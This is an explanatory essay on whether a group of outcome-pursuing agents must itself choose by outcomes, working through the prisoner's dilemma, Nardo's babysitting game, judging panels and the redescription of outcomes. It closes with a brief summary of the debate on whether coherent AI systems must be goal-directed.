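# Whether a group of agents that each pursue outcomes must itself pursue outcomes

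## Games, outcomes and what it means for a group to pursue something

People often speak of groups as agents, saying that a firm wants a larger market share or that a government is trying to bring inflation down. Philosophers and economists disagree about when such talk is literally true. One precise part of their disagreement is whether a group, considered as a single chooser, must choose by outcomes if all its members choose only by the outcomes they expect.

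Game theory, the usual tool for this question, is the mathematics of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the outcomes of such choices "might have been intended by none of the agents". An old story about the Battle of Delium shows how. A soldier at the front reasons that if the defence is going to hold, his presence will probably make no difference, and he may die for nothing. If the defence is going to fail, he is even more likely to die for nothing. Either way, he does better to run. Every other soldier is in the same position, and if they all reason this way, the line collapses before the enemy moves. This can happen even if none of them is a coward and each sincerely prefers that everyone stand and fight.

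### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the soldiers' problem to two players. In the usual story the police hold two partners in crime in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. A suspect who confesses while the other keeps silent goes free, and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a middling one. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Keeping silent counts as cooperating (with the other suspect, not with the police) and confessing counts as defecting. In numbers, where higher is better:

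| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two players, Row and Column, can each cooperate or defect. A profile is one choice for each player, so this game has four profiles. In the profile (cooperate, defect), Row cooperates and Column defects. The outcome is what a profile leads to, as the game describes it. Here it is a pair of payoffs, Row's and then Column's. A payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is by that player's own standards.

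The players need not be criminals, or even selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the case of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both give, each gets 3, and if both keep, each gets 1. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the other gets 4. The best payoff is now 4 instead of 5, but the payoffs are in the same order, and the argument for defecting depends only on that order.

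If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true for Column. Each can see this knowing only their own payoffs. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a profile from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking every profile:

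- From (cooperate, cooperate), Row can switch to defecting and go from 3 to 5. Not an equilibrium.
- From (defect, cooperate), Column can switch to defecting and go from 0 to 1. Not an equilibrium.
- From (cooperate, defect), Row can switch to defecting and go from 0 to 1. Not an equilibrium.
- From (defect, defect), either player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. This is an equilibrium, and the only one.

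People have doubted from the start that real players end up at the equilibrium. At the Rand Corporation in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the two did not defect every time. Flood and Dresher seem to have taken the game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash replied, in comments that Flood printed in his report, that behaviour over a hundred rounds does not show what it would be rational to do in a single one. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that real players reach the equilibrium, so "the group chooses the equilibrium" is still an assumption about how the members behave.

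Talking beforehand would not help the prisoners cooperate either, if nothing enforces their promises. Letting Column choose after seeing Row's move makes no difference. Column does better by defecting whether Row cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Row can foresee this, so Row expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and defects. Changing the payoffs does help. Armies have traditionally done this by executing deserters, which makes standing and fighting each soldier's best option.

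### One person choosing for both

Now suppose one person makes both choices, taking both players' payoffs into account. She will not pick (defect, defect), because (cooperate, cooperate) is better for both Row and Column. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016), a mathematical account of how large games can be built out of small ones, uses the dilemma to make the point that two agents who each maximise a payoff do not necessarily form something that maximises, since the two prisoners modelled as a single entity would both cooperate.

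This is right for the numbers above, but it requires an assumption about how to compare the players' payoffs. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so ruling out mutual defection doesn't require weighing one player against the other. Choosing mutual cooperation over (defect, cooperate) does, because Row prefers 5 to 3 and Column prefers 3 to 0. If the single chooser adds the payoffs, the four profiles total 6, 5, 5 and 2, so she picks mutual cooperation. But adding them assumes that a point for Row is worth the same as a point for Column, which is not part of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma notes that the dilemma itself requires no comparison between one player's payoffs and the other's.

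The single agent's choice can also change while the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 5 to 8, both players still do better by defecting, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But the total payoff is now 6 if both cooperate, 8 if only one defects, and 2 if both defect, so an agent who maximizes the total would have one player take advantage of the other. She could make this fair by tossing a coin to decide who defects, which would give each player 4 on average, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. With the original payoff of 5, the coin toss would give each only 2.5 on average. What one agent would do in the players' place therefore depends on what that agent cares about. We can safely say that no agent who prefers whatever is better for both players would have both defect, as the separate prisoners do.

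### What it is to choose by outcomes

An agent is goal-directed, or consequentialist in the sense used here, when it chooses options for what they lead to. A commuter who only wants to reach work early and cheaply chooses between the bridge and the tunnel based on arrival time and cost. If both get her there at the same time and cost the same, she has no reason to accept one and refuse the other. Someone who refuses the tunnel regardless, because he does not use tunnels, is not choosing by outcomes if these are described only by arrival time and cost. Consequentialism in moral philosophy is a different idea, a view about which acts are right, so an agent can be consequentialist in the sense used here and still pursue thoroughly bad outcomes.

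The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of game theory describes an economically rational player as one that can rank outcomes, can work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and picks the actions that yield its most-preferred outcome given what the others do. The player need not do any of this consciously, since natural selection or habit may have produced the disposition. Theorists who follow the economist Paul Samuelson leave psychology out. They define an agent's utility as whatever its behaviour suggests it is consistently trying to make more probable, and an agent as anything whose behaviour fits such a description. They like this definition partly because it covers a bee or a country as readily as a person. A group therefore counts as an agent if its choices fit the description.

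Maximising a ranking is a stronger condition than choosing by outcomes, though, even for a single agent. A shopper who will accept any jar of coffee at least as good as her usual brand chooses only by what she would get. She does not maximise, because she will accept such a jar even when a better one is on the shelf. This kind of agent is called a satisficer. Cleo Nardo's *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, which extends game theory to agents who do not maximise, includes satisficers among its players.

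There is no agreed definition of agency to settle which of these conditions counts. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, recommends giving up the search for a canonical definition and thinking of agency as several dimensions, each of which an agent may have to different degrees. That seems good advice for groups, because "the group has no goal of its own" can mean at least three things.

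### Three questions about a group

The first question is whether the members could have reached another outcome that they all prefer. In the prisoner's dilemma they could, and this is what people usually mean when they say that individual and group rationality conflict in this game.

The second is whether the group has one ranking of outcomes, a fixed order such that in every game it chooses whatever stands highest among the outcomes available. A single play of the dilemma cannot answer this. Someone could always say that the pair ranks 1, 1 at the top, however strange that would be. A second game answers it. Keep the same four outcomes and swap the two lopsided ones, so that cooperating alone now pays 5 and defecting alone pays 0:

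| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Row now does better by cooperating whatever Column does (3 rather than 0, or 5 rather than 1), and Column does better by cooperating whatever Row does. The only equilibrium gives them 3 each. Both games have the same possible outcomes, but the pair ends at 1, 1 in one and at 3, 3 in the other. No fixed ranking can put each of these outcomes above the other, so if the equilibrium is the pair's choice, the pair has no single ranking, even though Row and Column each have one.

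A group can lack a ranking of outcomes without wasting anything. *Why Subagents*, an essay on systems made up of several agents, gives the example of financial markets, which are the standard case of an efficient system but generally have no utility function. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. A market's behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which changes as they trade.

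The third question is whether the group's choices depend on outcomes, as the commuter's do. To pass this test, the group must accept either both or neither of any two profiles that lead to the same outcome. The prisoners pass, even though they end up with an outcome neither of them wants, because the dilemma's four profiles lead to four different outcomes and so no two profiles share an outcome.

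A spiteful official who makes both prisoners' choices and wants their payoffs to add up to as little as possible would pick (defect, defect), for a total of 2. Both prisoners would prefer another available outcome, so the answer to the first question is yes. Yet the official considers only outcomes and has a single ranking of them. Someone who learned only that both prisoners had defected could not tell whether two people had each looked after their own interests or one person had worked against both. An unwanted result is therefore compatible with choosing strictly by outcomes. Showing that a group does not choose this way requires a game in which two different profiles lead to the same outcome.

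### The positions

Nardo holds that such games exist, and that two players who each maximise their own payoff can form a pair whose choices do not depend on outcomes alone. One reply is that the outcomes are described in too little detail, and that the problem disappears once the description includes who did what. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* maintains that efficient agents combine into a further agent, whose preferences are about who gets which goods. Others count a group as an agent only if it has some organisation, such as a procedure for reaching decisions together, which two strangers in separate cells do not have. On another view, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a group is an agent whenever treating it as one is a good way to predict what it will do.

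## The view that agents who pursue outcomes can form a group that does not

Nardo's claim is mathematical, so anyone can check it by working through small games. This requires a definition of choosing by outcomes that applies equally to a person and to a group, and a rule for deriving how the group chooses from how its members choose. Both come from work in which computer scientists and economists describe players by something more general than payoffs. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) presents this work to economists, with a three-judge contest as its main example.

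### Contexts and choice rules

The three judges each vote for one of two contestants, A or B, and the majority wins. If judge 1 votes A and judge 3 votes B, whichever contestant judge 2 votes for will win. If judges 1 and 3 both vote A, A wins whatever judge 2 does. Judge 2 faces a different context in each case. A context is a function p from one chooser's set of options X to a set of outcomes R, where p(x) is the outcome that follows if she chooses x, with everything else fixed. It does not include who the other judges are, how many of them there are or why they voted as they did.

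A choice rule is a function from each context to the set of options that the chooser accepts, which may contain more than one option because there may be ties. Hedges and colleagues call it a selection function and Nardo calls it an optimiser. Maximising, the most familiar choice rule, accepts every option whose outcome is best by the chooser's own ranking, but any other function from contexts to sets of options is also a choice rule. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. If the list has bottles at 20, 30 and 40, he orders the one at 30. If the restaurant runs out of the bottle at 40, he orders the one at 20, although the one at 30 is still available. No fixed ranking of prices can explain both orders. He still chooses by price alone, so if two bottles cost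 30 he will accept either.

The diner therefore chooses by outcomes, if the outcome is the price he pays. A choice rule is outcome-based if, whenever it accepts an option x in a context p, it also accepts every option x′ that has the same outcome, so that p(x) = p(x′). (Hedges and colleagues call such a rule closed, and Nardo calls it consequentialist.) Hedges and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to another test. The test takes the options that the rule accepts in a given context, lists their outcomes, and then collects every option that leads to any of those outcomes. If this never adds an option to the original set in any context, the rule is outcome-based. If it does add one, the rule rejected that option for a reason other than its outcome.

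A player who maximises their own payoff meets this condition. If x gives the player the highest payoff available and x′ leads to the same outcome, then x′ also gives them that payoff. This is still true when an outcome is a list of everybody's payoffs and the player looks only at their own.

A judge who cares only about having voted for the winner does not pass. Hedges and colleagues take this judge from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to people entering a newspaper beauty contest, where the way to win is to pick the faces that other entrants will pick. Her choice rule is the fixed-point rule. It accepts a vote for a contestant if that contestant wins when she votes that way, and if no vote has this property, it accepts any vote. Suppose the other two judges have voted A. Then A wins whatever she does, but she accepts voting A and rejects voting B. Two options have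 the same outcome and she accepts only one of them. (One could count her own vote as part of the outcome, which is the idea behind the first reply to Nardo.)

### From the members' rules to the group's rule

Now take two players, each with a choice rule, and a game k that assigns an outcome to every pair of choices. The joint choice rule accepts the profile (x, y) when two conditions hold:

- x is acceptable to the first player in the context k(·, y), where the second player's choice stays at y;
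- y is acceptable to the second player in the context k(x, ·), where the first player's choice stays at x.

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) defines the rule this way and calls it the Nash product. If both players maximise, the rule accepts exactly the pure Nash equilibria, those in which nobody randomises. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) writes this as Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax, where argmax is the maising rule and ⊗ is the operation that combines two rules. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) calls the operation a sum and confirms that it yields mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

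If a whole profile counts as one option for the group, then a game is a context for the group, and the joint choice rule that the equation produces is a choice rule like the diner's or the judge's, so the same test applies to it. Nardo adds in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* that the order of combining makes no difference, so three players have the same joint rule whichever two are combined first.

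The members needn't be maximisers. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Row might maximise while Column satisfices, accepting any option at least as good for Column as cooperating. Row accepts only defecting. Column then gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and accepts both. So the pair accepts (defect, cooperate) and (defect, defect). If both players are satisficers of this kind, each accepts either option whatever the other does, so the pair accepts all four profiles.

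The joint rule assumes very little about the members' minds. Nardo points out that they need not know that the others are rational, or have any beliefs at all. Natural selection or neural network training, as well as reasoning, might explain why each member's choice is acceptable in its context. The rule does require that members choose separately. Capucci and colleagues say that their product models players who do not communicate, and they exclude any joint choice that doesn't break down into one independent choice per player. "The group accepts this profile" therefore means only that no member has reason to change its own choice while the others keep theirs. It does not mean that the members approved the profile together, and some of the replies to Nardo depend on this difference.

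Still, there is a reason to attribute this rule to a group of maximisers. Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, shows that Nash equilibrium is the only way of solving games that meets four conditions. First, if every player has an option that is best whatever the others do, the combination of those options must be a solution. Second, solutions must not depend on options that are worse for a player whatever the others do. The other two adapt conditions that economists usually place on individual choosers. Someone who picks a dish from a long menu should still pick it from a shorter menu that includes it, and someone who would pick it from each of two menus should pick it from the two combined. So a group that follows the joint rule chooses consistently in some of the ways a sensible individual does, but this doesn't settle whether it chooses by outcomes.

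### Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma

Nardo begins with a simpler property. A maximiser with a finite number of options always accepts at least one of them, but a pair of maximisers may accept nothing. The example is matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a penny, and player 1 wins the other's penny if the sides match, while player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 chooses the row:

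| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every profile, one player loses a penny and would have won one by showing the other side of the coin. No profile is therefore an equilibrium, so no profile satisfies the joint choice rule.

Game theorists usually fix this by letting players choose probabilities. If player 2 shows heads half the time, player 1 expects 0 from either heads or tails, and so cannot gain by changing. The same is true for player 2 if player 1 shows heads half the time. Both tossing a fair coin is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the only one, because if either player favours one side, the other can exploit that. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players can randomise like this. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (Hedges, 2013)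 extends the theorem to games whose players follow other choice rules. The empty result is therefore the least troubling of Nardo's three, since it comes from leaving coin tosses off the list of options.

Nardo's next example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two maximisers form a pair that does not maximise. No fixed ranking of the outcomes fits both what the pair does in that game and what it does when the two lopsided outcomes are swapped. Capucci and colleagues use the same game to model the prisoners and a single chooser who adds up the payoffs, and change only the choice rule.

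*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* distinguishes choosers for whom only the available outcomes matter from choosers for whom it also matters which options lead to them. A maximiser is of the first kind, and so is the diner, who needs to see only the prices. The pair of prisoners is of the second kind, because moving the lopsided outcomes leaves the same four outcomes available but changes which one the pair accepts. This is a strange way for a single agent to behave, but the pair still passes the outcome-based test, which nothing can fail unless two profiles have the same outcome.

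### The babysitting game

Nardo's last example is about two cousins. Angelica is babysitting Tommy, and their grandmother has given each of them a cookie. If Angelica is awake while Tommy sleeps, she steals his cookie. If Tommy is awake while Angelica sleeps, he causes mayhem and gets them both into trouble. If both sleep, or both stay awake, each keeps one cookie. The numbers below fit this story if a cookie is worth one point and getting into trouble leaves a child with nothing:

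| | Tommy sleeps | Tommy is awake |
|---|---|---|
| **Angelica sleeps** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Angelica is awake** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each number pair gives Angelica's payoff and then Tommy's. Checking the profiles one at a time:

- Both asleep, for 1, 1. Angelica can wake up and go from 1 to 2. Tommy would fall from 1 to 0 by waking, but one player who gains is enough. Not an equilibrium.
- Only Angelica awake, for 2, 0. Tommy can wake up and go from 0 to 1. Angelica would fall from 2 to 1 by going to sleep. Not an equilibrium.
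- Only Tommy awake, for 0, 0. Angelica can wake up and go from 0 to 1, and Tommy can go to sleep and do the same. Not an equilibrium.
- Both awake, for 1, 1. If Angelica goes to sleep she falls from 1 to 0, because Tommy causes mayhem. If Tommy goes to sleep he falls from 1 to 0, because Angelica steals his cookie. This is an equilibrium.

So the pair accepts both being awake and rejects both being asleep, although each child gets 1 either way. Their joint choice rule is therefore not outcome-based, even though Angelica and Tommy each have an outcome-based rule. One game is enough to prove the claim, which is only that such a pair can exist. Nardo takes this as a reason not to define an agent as something that chooses by outcomes, if the definition is supposed to cover groups.

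The example works whatever the exact numbers, as long as Angelica likes having two cookies better than one, Tommy minds losing his, and Angelica prefers keeping her cookie to getting into trouble. It also shows that a group can fail to choose by outcomes without ending up with a bad result. The soldiers who run away end up with something none of them wants, but no other profile is better for both cousins than 1, 1, since the only way to give Angelica more leaves Tommy with nothing.

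Randomising does not help here as it did in matching pennies. Angelica does better awake whatever Tommy does, so she gains nothing by randomising, and once she is certain to be awake, Tommy does better awake too. In matching pennies, randomising gives the pair an arrangement it can accept, but it also introduces the same problem, that the pair does not choose by outcomes. The pair accepts the arrangement in which both players toss a fair coin and each wins half the time. If player 1 tosses a coin and player 2 shows heads, each still wins half the time, yet the pair rejects this arrangement because player 1 could win every time by showing heads.

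Imperfect maximisers can also produce the failure. Ghani considers players who accept any option whose payoff is within some margin of the best. If Angelica and Tommy each have a margin of half a point, nothing changes, because Angelica would still gain a full point by waking instead of sleeping when Tommy sleeps. With a margin of one point or more, the pair passes the test in this game, but only because it accepts all four profiles.

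A sceptic could object that the example depends on a coincidence. If the cousins enjoyed sleeping peacefully at the same time, so that both being asleep was worth 1.01 to each, no two profiles would share an outcome and the game would not work as a counterexample. This is true, but the cousins still wouldn't look much more like an agent pursuing an outcome, since they would reject 1.01 each and accept 1 each. And in many real choices, it is no coincidence that different profiles share an outcome. For example, three judges can vote in eight ways, with only two possible winners.

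### Three judges who agree

Hedges and colleagues begin with a version in which judges 1 and 2 prefer A, judge 3 prefers B, and each judge tries to get the winner they prefer. They find three equilibria, AAA, AAB and BBB, where AAB means that judges 1 and 2 vote for A and judge 3 votes for B. This panel already fails the test, because A wins under both AAB and ABA, but only AAB is an equilibrium. Under ABA, judge 3 can switch to B and get the winner she wants.

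It would be natural to blame the disagreement between the judges, so suppose instead that all three prefer A. Now their interests are identical. The eight profiles fall into four kinds:

| Votes | Winner | Who would change their vote? | Does the group accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | Nobody | Yes |
| AAB, ABA, BAA | A | Nobody | Yes |
| ABB, BAB, BBA | B | Either judge who voted B | No |
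| BBB | B | Nobody | Yes |

BBB is an equilibrium even though nobody wants B. A judge who switches to A on her own doesn't change the winner, because the other two outvote her. In ABB, either judge 2 or judge 3 can make A win by switching to A. B wins in both cases, but the group accepts BBB, where the vote is unanimous, and rejects ABB, where it is close.

Larger panels fail too. Suppose five judges all prefer A. They can vote in 16 ways that make B win. In ten of these, B has exactly three votes, so any judge who voted B could reverse the result, and the group rejects those ten. In the other six, B has four or five votes, so no single judge can change the result, and the group accepts those six.

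BBB is not a very convincing account of what sensible judges would do. A judge who prefers A can never gain by voting B, and a theorist who rules out such pointless votes will rule out BBB. Ruling out pointless choices would not change the result in the babysitting game, because being awake is better for Angelica whatever Tommy does, and strictly better for Tommy given that she is awake. The babysitting game is therefore harder to dismiss, though the voting game does show that members with the same goal can form a group whose choices do not depend on outcomes alone.

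Suppose instead that three judges each want only to have voted for the winner. The group then accepts only AAA and BBB. It rejects AAB, for instance, because judge 3 has voted for the loser and would rather have voted A. A wins under both AAA and AAB, so this panel also fails the test. But this failure is no evidence for Nardo's claim, because each judge follows the fixed-point rule, which already depends on something besides the winner, so the members fail the test too. The same is true of a panel of what Hedges and colleagues call "punks", judges who want to be in the minority. This panel accepts any vote with one dissenter and rejects AAA, although A also wins under AAB. An example can support the claim only if the group's members pass the test themselves, as the judges who prefer A do.

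### Why the members pass and the group fails

The test for an individual keeps the context fixed and compares two options within it. But when a group moves from one profile to another, its members usually end up in different contexts. With both children asleep, Angelica compares the 1 she gets with the 2 she would get by waking. With both awake, she compares the 1 she gets with the 0 she would get by sleeping. Her standard and her current outcome are the same in both cases, but the alternative is different.

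Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on its neighbours, the profiles that one player could reach by changing one choice. In the babysitting game it also depends on which player can reach which neighbour, because the two profiles worth 1, 1 have the same neighbours, 2, 0 and 0, 0. When both children sleep, Angelica can bring about 2, 0, and she wants to. When both are awake, only Tommy can bring it about, by falling asleep, and he would lose his cookie.

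The example of the judges who all prefer A also shows that a choice can leave the outcome unchanged and still change what others can do. If judge 3 switches her vote from B to A, the votes go from BBB to BBA. B still wins, so she is indifferent between the two votes. But after her switch, either of the other judges could make A win by switching too, and each would do so.

This failure cannot occur when each player's payoff depends only on that player's own choice. In that case, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every player gets the highest payoff available to them. Any other profile with the same payoffs is therefore also an equilibrium. Such a group of maximisers does choose by outcomes, though it is a group only in a weak sense, since its members do not affect one another's payoffs.

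Asking members about outcomes instead of options does not fix the joint rule. Hedges and colleagues define an equilibrium of this kind, in which each player must find the profile's outcome good in their present context, whether or not they would accept their own choice. They prove that this is equivalent to the ordinary version for players whose own rules are outcome-based, so it does not help Angelica and Tommy. Angelica finds 1, 1 a good outcome when the alternative is trouble and a poor one when the alternative is a second cookie. For the judges who want to have voted for the winner, the new definition makes all eight profiles equilibria, including those in which a judge has plainly backed the loser. Hedges and colleagues conclude that the version about options is the right one for players like these.

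Nardo tentatively suggests that there may be something deep about "group-level deontology" arising from consequentialist members. Deontology is the moral view that some acts are right or wrong regardless of their results. The cousins as a pair have no such principle about sleep, although they seem to object to both sleeping as such. The options they accept depend entirely on what each of them could gain by acting alone. If the two options swapped places in the story, so that the sleeping child could steal and the waking child could be robbed, the pair would accept both sleeping and reject both being awake.

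Some game theory papers use the word "consequentialism" for a different condition, so their results do not contradict Nardo, though they can appear to. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) uses this condition in characterising Nash equilibrium, and *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) lists it among the conditions that Nash equilibrium satisfies. The condition is about copies of options. Two of a player's options are copies if they lead to the same payoffs for everyone, whatever the other players do. The condition requires that splitting an option into copies make no real difference to the solution. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) states it formally and notes that Nash equilibrium satisfies it, while logit quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better options more often but not always, violates it.

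Sleeping and being awake are not equivalent options for either cousin. If Tommy stays asleep, Angelica gets 1 by sleeping and 2 by waking. The payoffs are the same when both sleep as when both are awake only because both children's choices change. Nash equilibrium treats two options alike if they have the same results in all circumstances, but two profiles can have the same result without being treated alike.

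## The view that the failure lies in how outcomes are described

One reply to Nardo is that the babysitting game's description of outcomes leaves too much out. The game gives the same outcome to the profiles where both cousins sleep and where both stay awake only because it describes outcomes by their payoffs, and each child gets 1 either way. A parent looking in could easily tell the two apart. If they are different outcomes, a pair that accepts one and rejects the other may still be choosing by outcomes.

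People often make this allowance for individuals. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing from a bowl with only one. If the only outcomes are "an apple" and "nothing", no fixed ranking fits both choices. But the guest minds taking the last apple. If "the last apple" counts as a separate outcome, both choices fit a ranking that puts an apple that leaves another in the bowl first, nothing second and the last apple third.

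The finer description also has a precedent in game theory. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea 2025) notes that classical game theory typically identifies the consequences of a game with the sequence of moves the players actually make. In the babysitting game this gives four consequences, one for each profile, and the counterexample does not arise. So it is fair to ask why two of them should be merged.

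### Making the choice part of the outcome

Nardo anticipates the reply in a footnote to *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* and connects it to an old remark about moral philosophy. When someone makes a choice, the choice is itself one of the things that happen. If it therefore counts as one of its own consequences, every way of choosing is based on consequences.

The formal version takes any choice rule and any context p, and replaces p with a context p* in which p*(x) = (p(x), x). Each new outcome is a pair, made up of the old outcome and the option that led to it. The new rule accepts in p* exactly the options that the old rule accepts in p. It is outcome-based, and the proof takes two lines:

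1. Suppose the new rule accepts x, and x′ has the same outcome, so that (p(x), x) = (p(x′), x′).
2. Two pairs are equal only if both their parts are equal, so x = x′, and the rule accepts x′ because it accepts x.

(A choice rule must also cover contexts in which the second part of the outcome misreports the option. These never arise in practice, and the new rule can simply accept everything there.)

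For a group, x is a whole profile. The cousins' four outcomes become "1, 1 with both asleep", "2, 0 with only Angelica awake", "0, 0 with only Tommy awake" and "1, 1 with both awake". No two profiles share an outcome, so the pair passes the test for the same reason the two prisoners did. Each child still looks only at their own payoff, and the only equilibrium is still for both to be awake.

However, the proof uses no fact about the rule, so it works equally well for the judge who wants to have voted for the winner and for the commuter who refuses tunnels on principle. It also works for Angelica and Tommy individually, whatever their rules, because once an outcome includes a child's own option, no two of that child's options can share an outcome. Describing outcomes this way removes Nardo's contrast between members who choose by outcomes and a group that does not, but only because neither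 the members nor the group could then fail to count as choosing by outcomes. Nardo concludes that whether an agent is consequentialist "heavily depends on which physical consequences of the decision we are tracking". This is a significant concession, because the result about the cousins holds for outcomes described by payoffs, and nobody can state it without choosing some description.

### The pair still has no ranking

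Redescription gives the cousins less than it seems to. Take the variant in which sleeping and waking trade places:

| | Tommy sleeps | Tommy is awake |
|---|---|---|
| **Angelica sleeps** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Angelica is awake** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is now for both to be asleep. If both are awake, Angelica can go to sleep and get 2 instead of 1. Even under the finer description, "1, 1 with both asleep" and "1, 1 with both awake" are available outcomes in both games. Of these, the pair accepts only the second in the original game and only the first in this one, so no fixed ranking can account for its choices. Recording who did what makes the pair's choice rule outcome-based, but the pair is still not single-ranking.

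A single player can also have one property without the other, as the satisficing shopper does. Perea distinguishes a player who compares plans only by the probabilities they give to various consequences from a player who also has a utility function, a number for how good each consequence is. The second kind of player is always an example of the first, but Perea constructs a three-player game in which the reverse fails. One player there seems indifferent between consequences W and X, and between X and Z, and yet seems to prefer W to Y and Y to Z. No ranking allows this. (The two notions do coincide in many ordinary games, for instance when everyone sees all past moves, provided that the player's preferences have an expected utility form and no plan is at least as good as another under every belief and sometimes better.)

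A different redescription can supply the ranking. It records the payoffs and whether any child could do better if they alone acted differently, but not who did what. In the original game, both asleep becomes "1, 1, and somebody could do better", while both awake becomes "1, 1, and nobody could do better". A ranking that puts every "nobody could do better" outcome at the top fits the pair's choice in both games, and in any other game that has an equilibrium. It doesn't fit in matching pennies, where somebody could always do better, so a maximiser of this ranking would accept all four profiles while the pair accepts none.

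This is the best candidate for something the pair pursues, but it is just the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Saying that the pair wants outcomes from which nobody would move adds nothing to saying that it accepts the profiles from which nobody would move. And whether Angelica could do better by waking depends on something that did not happen, which is a strange thing to include in an outcome.

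### Consequences that include what might have happened

It is not unheard of, though. In Perea's example, a man is quarrelling with his friend Barbara. He can stay, leave quietly, or leave and slam the door. If he stays, Barbara will either shout or make her point without raising her voice. Suppose he would slam the door if he believed Barbara would have shouted, and leave quietly if he believed she would not have.

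If consequences include only what people actually do, there are four: he stays and she shouts, he stays and she doesn't, he slams the door, or he leaves quietly. Barbara does not act once he has left, so what she would have done does not change the consequences of slamming the door. He still cares what she would have done, so he does not choose by consequences. Perea then adds what Barbara would have done to the description of each departure. This gives six consequences instead of four, and he now counts as a consequentialist. Perea calls this step "consequentialization".

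Moral philosophers call a related move consequentialising, and James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have both defended versions of it. For example, a ban on breaking promises doesn't seem to be about outcomes, but it can be restated as a ranking of outcomes that counts a broken promise as bad. The ban forbids a person to break one promise even to stop five other people from breaking theirs, so the ranking must vary from person to person, with each ranking their own broken promise below other people's. With enough adjustments of this kind, a theory about outcomes can forbid exactly the acts that the ban forbids.

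A drawback of the six-consequence description of the quarrel is that, as Perea points out, it puts no restriction on how the man's preference between slamming the door and leaving quietly may depend on his beliefs about Barbara. The description also fits somebody with the opposite temper, who slams the door only when he believes that Barbara would have stayed calm.

Following the economist Peter Hammond, Perea holds that the consequences should contain whatever the player could care about, which may be a coarser description than the sequence of moves. A chess player might care only about winning, drawing or losing, and economists often assume that people care only about the money they end up with. What counts as a consequence is, in Perea's words, "a personal object". This makes sense for a chess player, because we can ask the player what they care about, but it is less clear how to apply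 it to a pair of cousins who have never decided anything together.

### Any behaviour maximises something

If outcomes can be redescribed freely enough, anything counts as a maximiser. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is known for this argument, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a short version of it. It is an objection to the inference, made by some people, that a highly capable AI system would be coherent and would therefore pursue goals. In this debate, an agent is coherent if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

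The argument assigns utility to whole histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done up to some moment. After each possible history, the action the agent would in fact take next gets 1, every other action gets 0, and the utility is the total. Over ten steps, the agent's actual behaviour scores ten, and any other course of action scores at most nine. Any agent therefore maximises the utility function built from its own behaviour in this way. AI Impacts concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, and so does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

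*Consequentialists*, an essay on what makes something an agent, illustrates this with a rock. If a utility function assigns 1 to everything the rock has done and 0 to everything it might have done instead, the rock counts as optimising that function. The essay therefore proposes counting only reasonably simple utility functions, which excludes the rock's because it is just a list of the rock's past behaviour.

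Shah argues that coherence does not imply goals without some further premise, which leaves open whether agents with goals exist and whether AI systems will have them. The case of the cousins needs a further premise too. Some description of the outcomes makes it true that even the rock chooses by outcomes, so the existence of such a description cannot be the only ground for saying that the cousins do. A defender of the reply therefore needs a reason for adding the particular details that make the cousins count as choosing by outcomes, and a rule for when to stop adding them.

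### Which details may count

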